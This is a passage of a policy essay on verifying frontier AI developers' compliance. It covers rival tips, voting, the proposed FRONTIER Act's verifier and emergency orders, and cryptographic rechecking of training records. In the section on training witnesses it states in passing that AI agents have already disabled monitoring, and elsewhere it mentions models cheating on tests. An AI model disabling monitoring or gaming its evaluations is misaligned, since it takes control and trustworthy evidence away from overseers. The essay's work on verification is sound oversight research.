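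Carnegie and Carson tested the idea with new data on intelligence disclosures and the known cases of countries seeking nuclear weapons. They found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA once it got better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument to commercially sensitive information. It draws on interviews and, according to a 2021 review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, on data about how 106 international organisations handle sensitive material.

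The finding on sharing is plausible and fits what practitioners say. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing is risky for both the agencies and the inspectors but considers it critical to verification. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy. Baker recounts that Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to greatly strengthen the inspections. Stronger inspections could have discouraged secret facilities even without more intelligence sharing.

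AI developers would face a similar dilemma. One of Larkfield's rivals might hear about a secret training run from a newly hired engineer, or from a company that sells chips to both. Telling the other members would expose the engineer to a lawsuit or lose the supplier a customer. The rival could instead tell the intermediary in confidence. The intermediary could then look for the run in Larkfield's records and report only what it found there, which would also keep the rival's claims out of the evidence file.

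However, Carnegie and Carson find that governments that share confidential tips gain some leverage over the organisation by choosing what to share. A developer with good contacts could use accurate tips to have its competitors inspected repeatedly while it received less scrutiny itself. The intermediary should probably keep a record of who sent each tip, so that a later reviewer can check whether one member had steered its attention.

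### When the judges are competitors

The chemical treaty's voting rules work badly with four members. Stopping an inspection would take three quarters of the members, or three votes. If the accuser and the accused may not vote on this, only two developers can, so they could not stop even an absurd request. A verdict against Larkfield would need two thirds of the members, which rounds up to three votes. Larkfield would vote for itself, so all three of its rivals would have to vote against it.

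Requiring three rivals to agree protects Larkfield less than it seems to. The OPCW's Council can withstand a few partisan votes because most of its 41 members have no stake in a given dispute, but each of these three would gain if Larkfield had to stop training for a month. They also couldn't correct their bias by studying the evidence, because they aren't allowed to see it. Competition authorities might also ask why three companies had voted to restrict a fourth.

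Members might also be biased toward acquittal. A rival that rents computing power to Larkfield might vote to acquit it, and so might one with a doubtful training run of its own. Others might want the agreement to survive. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations often weakens the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. Enforcers who understand this expose only some of the violations they know about. Three developers that valued their agreement could likewise decide that 4.3 million chip-hours was a bookkeeping error, without the public ever learning of it.

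The penalty for abuse would also need to be much tougher. Paying for a few inspectors' flights and hotels would not deter a company that hoped to distract a competitor during the month of a major release.

Rivals, though, are more likely than governments to respond to a violation. Iklé worried that nobody would respond, and states have often ignored cheating in distant countries. Larkfield's competitors would feel the effects of an undeclared model within months and would have strong reason to react. They are therefore less likely to need a vote on guilt to prompt them to act, and more likely to misuse one. It would be wiser to let someone without a stake decide whether Larkfield broke its promise, as the OPCW's members eventually did with attribution in Syria. The members would then choose among penalties they had agreed in advance.

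Under any agreement, the members keep the last part of the judgment, because a developer that disbelieves a finding can always leave. Leaving is also its easiest response. It does Larkfield little harm, and it frees the other three from safety commitments that were meant to protect everyone else.

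## Government orders and review by courts

A government could provide a judge with no stake in the outcome, which four competing developers cannot find among themselves. An adverse finding would then start a public procedure in which the intermediary would report to an official, the official could order the developer to change or stop what it was doing, and the developer could ask a court to overturn the order.

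The main advantage of a government order is that a developer cannot opt out of it. A law binds companies that never signed an agreement as well as those that signed one and regret it. Officials can also force a developer to hand over its electricity readings, whereas arbitrators can only draw unfavorable conclusions if it refuses. Courts usually publish their reasons, so once a judge had interpreted a phrase like "in conjunction with", the next company to dispute it would know how it had been interpreted.

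Officials have interests of their own, however. They may want to help a company the president likes or punish one he dislikes, and they will learn companies' secrets. If an official can stop a developer's work, the law has to specify what the official must prove, how soon, and to whom.

### The status of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed design for such a procedure is an American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It is not law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By the end of November, the committee was not publicly known to have held the hearing.

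Members have proposed several changes. After the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, pushed for new language on containing AI models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, but the full text was not yet public. The revised version would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the July text would displace them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Politico also reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

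Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses with the old Congress and someone will have to reintroduce it. The July text is the latest complete version of the bill, which may never become law. None of the reported changes concerns how a developer can contest a finding.

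### An ordinary adverse report, day by day

The strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that there are roughly five. Each would have to hire a private inspector, called an independent verification organisation. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these inspectors. The inspector would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months.

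It would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Larkfield's rivals are asking only whether it kept its promise about training runs. The bill would cover that promise if Larkfield had written it into its published safety framework, because it would require large developers to follow their own frameworks and hire an outside auditor every year to check.

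Suppose Larkfield is large enough to need a verifier, and the verifier concludes that Larkfield's controls on training are inadequate because 4.3 million chip-hours are missing.

On day 0, the verifier sends its report to the under secretary and Larkfield at the same time. The report covers the verifier's methods, the limits on what it could see, the deficiencies it found and the corrections it recommends. Larkfield has no right to see a draft. This prevents Larkfield from talking the verifier out of a finding before anyone else reads it, but any error Larkfield could have quickly corrected still reaches the government. Brundage and colleagues' proposal is better on this point because it gives companies a structured chance to correct facts. The under secretary could add such a step by regulation.

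By day 14, Larkfield must tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. Under the bill, the finding is presumed right at this stage. Larkfield can write that a cooling fault had switched off 2,000 chips, but nobody has to rule on whether that is true.

The verifier that made the finding also judges Larkfield's reply. It has seven days, until day 21, to issue a signed opinion on whether Larkfield's plans are adequate.

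By day 30, Larkfield must send the under secretary a summary of the main findings together with the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It can be fined up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation in what it sends the under secretary, which should discourage it from describing a serious finding as a minor one.

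Larkfield makes the redactions itself, but it may remove only what it reasonably needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or privacy. It must describe and justify each redaction. If the under secretary, the US attorney general or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive reports considers a redaction too broad, the under secretary has 30 days to review the redaction and may read the full report in private. If the challenge were made on the day of publication, the decision would come by day 60.

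This addresses a gap in the terms that evaluators negotiated with developers in 2026, most of which either left unclear who made the final decision on redactions or gave that decision to the developer. But rivals and members of the public cannot ask for a review. They would depend on an official noticing that Larkfield had redacted too much, and they could not get the file through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it.

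The under secretary can also order a fresh assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding. This is the part of the ordinary procedure most like the review of Larkfield's electricity readings. It would work best if a second verifier did it, but the bill does not require that. Larkfield has no right to demand a fresh assessment, and the under secretary has no deadline for ordering one.

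The verifier must send another report within seven days if it learns that an earlier clean finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections no longer suffice, or that something the developer reported has become inaccurate. Each of these updates would make the verdict harsher or correct the developer's account. If the verifier discovers that the chips were switched off after all, the bill does not require it to tell anyone before its next regular report, which could be nearly six months away. The duty to publish also covers only regular reports, so the public might wait just as long to learn that a clean finding no longer holds.

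### Whether the developer can appeal

The July text provides no appeal against an ordinary adverse report. Larkfield could not easily get one under general administrative law either, because courts review agencies' decisions and the verifier is a private organisation.

Larkfield could sue the verifier for defamation or breach of contract. The broad immunity the bill gives verifiers covers only claims for losses from a catastrophe, so it would not block a suit over a false accusation. But a lawsuit could take years, and the contract might limit what Larkfield could claim.

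Defenders of the bill could say that an appeal is unnecessary because the report is only an expert opinion. The bill penalises a developer for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but not merely because a verifier judged its safeguards inadequate. Later regulations could, however, require corrections. To penalise Larkfield for breaking its own framework, the government would have to sue, and Larkfield could then present its electricity readings to a judge.

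Some supporters consider the ordinary report too weak. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, praised the bill but asked for government tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If Congress agreed, the case for allowing appeals would become much stronger, because an opinion that nobody can contest would lead to an order.

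The report can do harm even without an order. Larkfield has to publish it, and customers, investors and the other three developers will react to it before any court gets involved. Super Micro lost about a third of its value in a day after its auditor resigned. A short appeal on facts, heard by a second verifier within the 30 days before publication, would avoid some of this harm without delaying publication.

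The developer also has an informal remedy, even when the finding is right, because it chooses and hires its own verifier and the bill does not stop it from switching after a bad report. The bill has no equivalent of Item 304, which requires a company to explain publicly why its auditor left, but the under secretary could include one in the rules on conflicts of interest.

### What the verifier risks

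The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models that the verifier assessed turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. It is no defence that the verifier acted in good faith and followed its approved methods.

The bill has no matching rule for wrong accusations, but a verifier that makes one could still be penalized. It would break the law if it knowingly misrepresented something important. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if it fails in its legal duties or departs from its approved plan so far that it can no longer do its job properly. A careless verifier might also get into trouble because its lead assessor has to certify that each report is accurate. But a verifier that followed its plan and honestly misread Larkfield's logs would probably keep its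 licence.

Larkfield's verifier would therefore have a reason to report any doubt about the repair tickets and recommend a correction as a precaution. But Larkfield pays the verifier and could replace it, which encourages leniency. Nobody knows which pressure would be stronger, so it would be unwise to rely on them to cancel out. The under secretary could reduce the pressure to over-report by treating repeated false alarms as evidence that a verifier's methods do not work.

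### The emergency route

Suppose the verifier finds that the missing chip-hours produced an undeclared model, that Larkfield's staff are already using it, and that it can carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. If the verifier also determines that the model's safeguards are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

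The secretary can then issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the development, release or internal use of the model. The secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent, and may act before a technical assessment is complete. Larkfield must normally first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The secretary can skip these steps if the risk is too urgent, but must explain why in writing.

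The parties may also dispute what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, this covers a risk that exists today even if any catastrophe is years away. Larkfield would argue that "imminent" has to mean more than that.

The order takes effect as soon as Larkfield receives it. Violations cost up to $10 million each, and every day counts as a new violation. Anyone who willfully violates the order can go to prison for up to ten years. Larkfield has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the application.

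The hearing gives Larkfield much more than the ordinary route does, because the secretary must hand over all the information the order was based on, with no stated exception for anonymous sources or classified material. If the secretary looked only at the verifier's report, Larkfield might receive nothing else, so it should press for the file behind the report.

The secretary also has the burden of proof. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), describes this as the burden of justifying the order. The Act's text requires "adequate evidence" but doesn't define it. This could mean that the risk is more likely than not, or only that a sensible official could believe the risk exists. Congress should specify which, because in an emergency the evidence will often meet the lower standard but not the higher one.

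The secretary issued the order, may choose the hearing officer, and makes the final determination, so the hearing is not an appeal to someone independent. The secretary can issue a final order, with written findings, only after making that determination. Larkfield can challenge the final order in court.

The table gives the latest date for each step, counted from the day Larkfield receives the provisional order. It assumes the secretary uses all the time allowed and Larkfield sues on the day of the final order.

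| Step | Larkfield applies for a hearing at once | Larkfield waits until the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Day 0 | Day 10 |
| Secretary's decision after the hearing | Day 30 | Day 40 |
| Provisional order ends, or a final order replaces it | Day 37 | Day 45 |
| Court sets a schedule for the case | Day 47 | Day 55 |
| Final order ends unless the secretary renews it | Day 127 | Day 135 |

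If the secretary fails to decide on time, the provisional order still ends on day 45 and a final order cannot follow it, which gives the secretary a useful incentive to hold the hearing. Larkfield can also ask the secretary to withdraw the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

### The wait for a court

No court can review or suspend the provisional order until there is a final one, so Larkfield may have to wait 45 days before a judge can act. The only exception is for a constitutional challenge to the emergency powers themselves or to the secretary's authority under the Act. A 45-day order could have covered most of the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. By the time a judge could hear the case, a rival might already have released a better model.

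A lawsuit would not automatically suspend the final order, but the court could. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would hear every such case. The court has to set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can, but it has no deadline for its ruling. The secretary can renew the final order every 90 days on a new finding that the risk is still imminent.

The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This standard resembles the review for error that arbitrators might apply to an inspector's finding. Courts using it normally consider only the evidence the official had, so if Larkfield saved its electricity readings for court instead of producing them at the secretary's hearing, the judge might never consider them.

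A provisional order that expires is even worse for a developer that did nothing wrong. The secretary could stop Larkfield's work for 45 days and never issue a final order. No court could then review the provisional order, and the bill provides no compensation. The secretary could not issue the same order again unless the facts had materially changed, but Larkfield would have lost those 45 days without anyone independent deciding whether the accusation was true. Congress could fix this by letting a developer ask for a ruling after the order ends.

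Still, 45 days is much shorter than the fifteen and a half months that ordinary arbitration might take. The bill also protects developers from informal pressure by making the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could immediately challenge any other attempt in court.

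Developers might have fewer protections under a competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying the order. The bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not cover the attack.

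### For and against interim restrictions

A private agreement also raises the question of whether to restrict a developer before a final ruling. The case for doing so is that a later ruling cannot undo some harms. If Larkfield releases the weights of a dangerous model, others will copy them within hours, and a court cannot get the copies back. Without a restriction, a guilty developer also benefits from delay. It could finish the disputed training run during the appeal, so it would have reason to object to everything.

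The case against acting on an early accusation is that it rests on less evidence than a final one, and a mistake hurts an innocent developer while its rivals profit. A ban on internal use can also make a company less safe if its staff rely on the model to monitor other systems or find security flaws. Under the bill, an order would by default also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the damage could extend to the next generation of models.

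Officials could also abuse this power for political ends. The president can dismiss the secretary. A company that knows an official can stop its main product for 45 days may give in on other matters to stay on good terms. The rule against informal restrictions would not help much if nobody had to state the threat.

Most of these objections apply to broad restrictions. The bill allows narrow ones that cover particular users, particular uses or a model without specified safeguards. Larkfield's agreement with its rivals could likewise bar it from training runs above 3 million chip-hours during its appeal, but let it sell its existing models and do smaller experiments. Such a narrow limit, imposed immediately, seems justified for a few weeks if the inspectors have shown that a large run could have happened. Stopping all of Larkfield's work would require evidence of danger, and missing chip-hours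 are not enough.

The agreement should also specify who pays if the finding is wrong. Rivals that seek a restriction could deposit security, as under WIPO's rules. But a government is unlikely to accept this condition, since it acts for the public and not for its own gain.

### Illinois, California and the European Union

Illinois has enacted a law, SB 315, that makes audits compulsory from 2028. *MINT Research's Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. A developer that writes the summary controls the first public account of a bad audit. If the state then sought a penalty in court, the developer could presumably dispute the auditor's finding there.

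The July text of the FRONTIER Act would displace the Illinois audits. Under Trahan's revision, stricter state rules would stay in force, and a developer might have to answer two inspectors who disagreed about the same safeguards. Even the July text would not displace general state laws, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on public nuisance and unfair competition, could probably continue.

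Two California bills from 2025 attached other consequences to an audit. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A developer that lost its certificate would have lost that defence, but could have kept selling the model. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency that accepted reports of their misconduct. A wrongly accused developer's staff could have complained about the auditor, but this would not have reversed the finding.

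The European Union's AI Act has a separate enforcement procedure for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and the European Commission has had the power to use it since August 2026. The Commission acts as both verifier and secretary. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

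The Commission must normally give developers at least ten working days to state their case before it takes a measure against them, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear them afterwards. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can then cancel the fine, or reduce or increase it to the amount the court considers right, whereas an American judge reviewing an emergency order could decide only whether the order was reasonable and lawful.

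A developer can also ask the EU's courts to annul a binding decision as soon as the Commission adopts it. As in the American bill, the decision stays in effect during the lawsuit unless a court suspends it.

### The White House Accord

The American government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

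These terms bring an outside inspector into each company but do not settle who would hear a company's challenge to the inspector's finding, whether the other signatories would see the evidence, or whether the company would have to stop anything in the meantime. Since the accord is not legally enforceable, a company could reject its inspector's finding and carry on, and the other five could not sue it for breaking the accord.

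## Rechecking secret evidence without exposing it

Whoever hears Larkfield's appeal, whether a tribunal, the other members or a court, can either redo the inspectors' work or trust it. The choice of inspector matters less if a second reviewer can redo the work without spreading Larkfield's secrets, because that reviewer can catch mistakes. Otherwise, those hearing the appeal can only judge whether the inspectors seem honest and careful, and the developers will fight much harder over who appoints them.

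Confidentiality advisers and secured rooms protect secrets by limiting who sees the evidence. Computer scientists have been developing methods that let a reviewer confirm one claim about a computation while learning little else. These methods already work for some claims, but they rely on records that a developer has to start keeping long before anyone accuses it.

### Records to keep before a dispute

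Larkfield's late repair tickets might be invented, but honest companies also catch up on paperwork before an inspection, and a reviewer can't tell which happened here. Larkfield could have avoided this problem with cryptographic commitments, which fix a file's contents as of a certain date without revealing them.

Larkfield would run each day's tickets through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Larkfield would send the hash to the intermediary, which would record the time. If a dispute arose months later, Larkfield would show the tickets to a reviewer, who would run the same program. If the new hash matched the one the intermediary received, the tickets had not been changed since the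 recorded time.

A rival that got the hash might use it to test guesses about what was in the file. If it suspected that a ticket read "2,000 chips off", it could hash those words and see whether the result matched. Larkfield can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

A developer with a million records can send one hash that covers all of them. It combines the records' hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Larkfield can later show a reviewer a single record, along with about 20 hashes that prove it belonged to the original set, and keep the other records hidden. Larkfield can also include in each log entry the hash of the entry before it, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain.

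For a reviewer to repeat part of a training run, the developer has to save versions of the model during the run, the training data in its original order and the internal state of the training program, as well as logs. To repeat a test of a model's abilities, the reviewer needs the version of the model that was tested, the prompts, the tools the model could use, the software versions and the scoring program.

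The rules for judging the result also need sealing. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking neural network outputs, includes the permitted margin of error in the commitment so that neither side can change it during a dispute. Developers could seal a scoring rule the same way, including how it counts runs in which the model cheated.

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since it was sealed, but not that it was true. Larkfield could seal a false ticket on the day of the supposed fault. But it would have to invent the fault before it knew it needed an excuse, so daily sealing is a useful safeguard even against a dishonest developer.

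### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If the intermediary reruns a training job that Larkfield declared and gets a different model, Larkfield's log may be false, or the intermediary may have made a mistake. A third complete run would be slow and expensive.

Refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described for ordinary computer programs in 2013, avoids the third run. It relies on the fact that two parties who start from the same point and finish at different ones must have diverged somewhere. Training suits this approach because it consists of many small steps. In each one, the program processes some data and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For a run of a million steps, the procedure would be:

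1. The referee confirms that both parties started with the same model and data, and that their final models have different hashes.
2. The referee asks each party for the hash of its model after step 500,000.
3. If the two hashes match, the referee searches the second half of the run. If they differ, the referee searches the first half.
4. The referee keeps halving the range until one step remains, with matching hashes before it and different hashes after it.
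5. The referee runs that step and sees which party's record is correct.

If the parties diverged at step 640,000, the search would begin like this:

| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Range left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | match | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | differ | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | match | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | differ | 625,000 to 687,500 |

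After 20 rounds of halving, only one of the million steps is left, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. If each step took a second, the whole run would take about eleven and a half days, and the referee would have to repeat only one second of it.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. The referee first finds the disputed training step, then the disputed operation within it, such as a single multiplication of two tables of numbers. *Verde* replaces halving with a faster search, in which each party sends a batch of hashes at once, then reruns only the stretch where the two batches diverge, saving records more often. If the parties save 20 versions of the model at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

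The records take fairly little storage and computing time for a model with 8 billion weights. Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 saved versions of such a model take up a few hundred gigabytes, and that hashing one version takes about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor.

The method guarantees the right answer only if at least one party is honest. If both are wrong, the referee will expose one of them and accept the other's false result. In Larkfield's case the second party would be the intermediary, so a reviewer who suspected both would need someone else to do a third run.

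Verde also does more to reduce computing than to protect secrets. Its referee has the model's design, starting weights and training data. A customer who hired two companies to train its model would already know all this, but Larkfield would have to reveal it to the intermediary and then to the referee. In principle the referee could work with far less, since the inputs to a single disputed operation may take up only dozens of megabytes. The intermediary would still need everything to rerun the job. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, but they call such a facility "a tall order" for rival states. Four companies in the same country might find one more easily.

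The intermediary could also replay random steps during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that signs a record of every step, adds it to a chain that the developer cannot edit without detection, and replays some of the steps. It slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. If such a system replayed a random 1% of steps, for example, it would miss a single false step 99% of the time, but it would miss every one of 300 false steps only about 5% of the time. Liu and Sharma designed the records so that a cheating developer cannot easily confine its changes to a few weights, where they would be hard to notice.

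The certificate keeps the training technique private, and it can reveal the use of undeclared data without revealing the data itself. However, the fast version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines. That assumption is risky because AI developers employ some of the world's best programmers, and AI agents have already disabled monitoring.

### When honest chips disagree

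All these comparisons can make an honest developer look noncompliant, because two chips can run the same program correctly and get slightly different results. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. For example, a calculator that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

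AI chips carry out thousands of additions at once, in an order that depends on the chip's design and sometimes on timing. A different order can change how the results are rounded. Even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash, and the gap between the original model and the rerun can grow over many training steps. An intermediary that reran Larkfield's job on another type of chip would probably get a mismatch even if Larkfield had told the truth.

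One remedy is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a library of standard operations that does this. Different chips then produce exactly the same results, but lose some of the speed of working in parallel. On an A100, an AI chip from Nvidia, training a model of 1 billion weights took 67% longer than usual. Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion weights took 126% longer. Larkfield would have to accept the delay during the original run, before any accusation. A run of 3 million chip-hours would need another 2 million if it took 67% longer.

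The library also works on only one chip at a time, and only with a number format more precise than the ones developers often use to save time and memory. Extending it to many chips is possible in principle, but Arun and colleagues left that to future work. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, so their results do not show that anyone could settle a dispute over such a run.

Another remedy is to accept small differences. Yao and colleagues ran four models on four types of chip to measure how much each operation's results normally vary, and set a tolerance for each operation. If two parties' results differ by more than that, a referee narrows the dispute to one operation in about 11 rounds of halving. If the remaining difference is within the limits of correct arithmetic but larger than chips normally produce, a small committee repeats the operation and votes. The system slowed an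 8-billion-weight model by 0.3%.

The tolerance has to be tight enough to catch cheating. Yao and colleagues simulated attackers who knew the tolerances and tried to change a model's answer while staying within them. No attack succeeded against the measured tolerances, even when they were made three times looser, and the system never accused an honest party. Under looser tolerances derived from theory, up to 2.4% of attacks on the 8-billion-weight model succeeded. These results are good, but they cover running models, not training them. The system was also built for models with public weights, which anyone can rerun.

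Disputes over which model produced an answer may be easier to settle. Language models normally choose among likely words at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the developer and the checker agree on the starting number for these random choices, the developer has almost no freedom to vary the answer. *DiFR* (2025) reports that such a check could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a heavily compressed copy within 300 tokens (words or parts of words). *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that makes every answer exactly reproducible and publishes it in encrypted form, after which others have a fixed period to challenge it.

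The dispute over whether Google's Deep Think ran on a newer model was partly of this kind. If Google had logged a few hundred answers with the random numbers used to generate them, an intermediary could have rerun them on both models and compared the results without needing to understand how either model worked.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a claim about secret data is true without revealing the data. The auditor does not have to repeat the computation, so only the developer needs the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes one version for language models. The auditor knows the model's architecture, a commitment to its weights, the test material and a claimed score. The proof shows that the committed weights produce that score.

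Developers could also prove that a particular model gave a particular answer, or that they carried out every step of its training correctly on data they had committed to (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that they belong together. Auditors can later ask questions about either. This would suit an appeal, where a reviewer may think of a question that nobody asked during the inspection.

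The obstacle is how much computation a proof takes. Arun and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that making a proof took at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. That overhead has since fallen quickly. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. By November 2026, *Sable* (2026) reported proving times 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's, after adjusting for model size and text length. Some of this gain came from a faster chip, and Sable does not yet keep the weights secret. FlashProve, a competing system that does, took 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight in use.

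If that rate held for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, proving 1,000 tokens would take one chip about 56 seconds. Proving a 10-million-token test would take about six and a half days, or less with more chips. FlashProve's figure comes from short texts, so long tasks would take more time than these estimates. Even so, a developer accused of misreporting a test score could probably afford such a proof within a few years, perhaps sooner.

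Proving a whole training run is much further from being practical. Proving a run that trains the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 156 million chip-hours at FlashProve's rate, even without counting the work of adjusting the weights. That is more than three times what Larkfield's entire cluster supplies in a quarter.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that takes less computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, but each check also reveals some of the weights. Larkfield might accept showing those weights to a confidentiality adviser, though not to its rivals.

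Zero-knowledge proofs might help Larkfield most with its electricity meter, where the calculation is far smaller. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) examines claims that depend on something outside the computer, such as a physical measurement or a person's judgment. It finds that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such claims, but that one can if the outside source cryptographically signs each answer. If Larkfield's meter signed its readings, Larkfield could prove to its rivals that 2,000 chips had drawn almost no power for 28 days without revealing how many chips it owned. An engineer would still have to visit the hall to check that the meter measured the right cables.

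### The AVERI and Google pilot

In the summer of 2026 AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage heads, tested a Google model without seeing its weights or letting Google see the test questions. The trial used an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the computer's owner cannot read it. Google described the trial on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, where Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain that previously either outside testers had to hand over their questions or the developer had to hand over its model.

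AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts. OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

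Both sides had to approve the code before the enclave would run it, according to MINT Research's summary of the project's technical report. This let each side check that the other's code would not expose its secrets. Code that one side wanted to hide could use only functions from an approved list, none of which could reach the network, so AVERI could approve some code that it was not allowed to read. AVERI alone decrypted and graded its results, then gave Google a confidential report.

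A reviewer could use the same arrangement to repeat a disputed test. Larkfield would load the weights it had committed to, and the reviewer would bring new questions of the same kind, so Larkfield could not have trained the model to pass them. The reviewer could also compare the hash of the weights with one recorded when Larkfield first used the model, to check that Larkfield had not submitted a weaker model.

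The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor restricted to the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's report of what it was running. In a dispute, the accused company would be vouching for the machine that was testing it, so rivals would probably insist on another company's cloud. The partners published no score, so outsiders can judge the method but not whether AVERI reached the right conclusion.

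The 2026 pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial because it used a commercial model, though one small enough to fit on a single chip. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the earlier trial, in which staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested an enclave with an open-source model instead of one of Anthropic's own.

Enclaves are not yet practical for models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. They also protect poorly against someone who can physically attack the chip, which is a problem if the accused developer owns the building that houses it. Enclaves add less than 5% to the computing required, by Nvidia's measurements, but the pilot's technical report found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort. An agreement among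 developers could settle much of that paperwork in advance.

### Limits of recomputation

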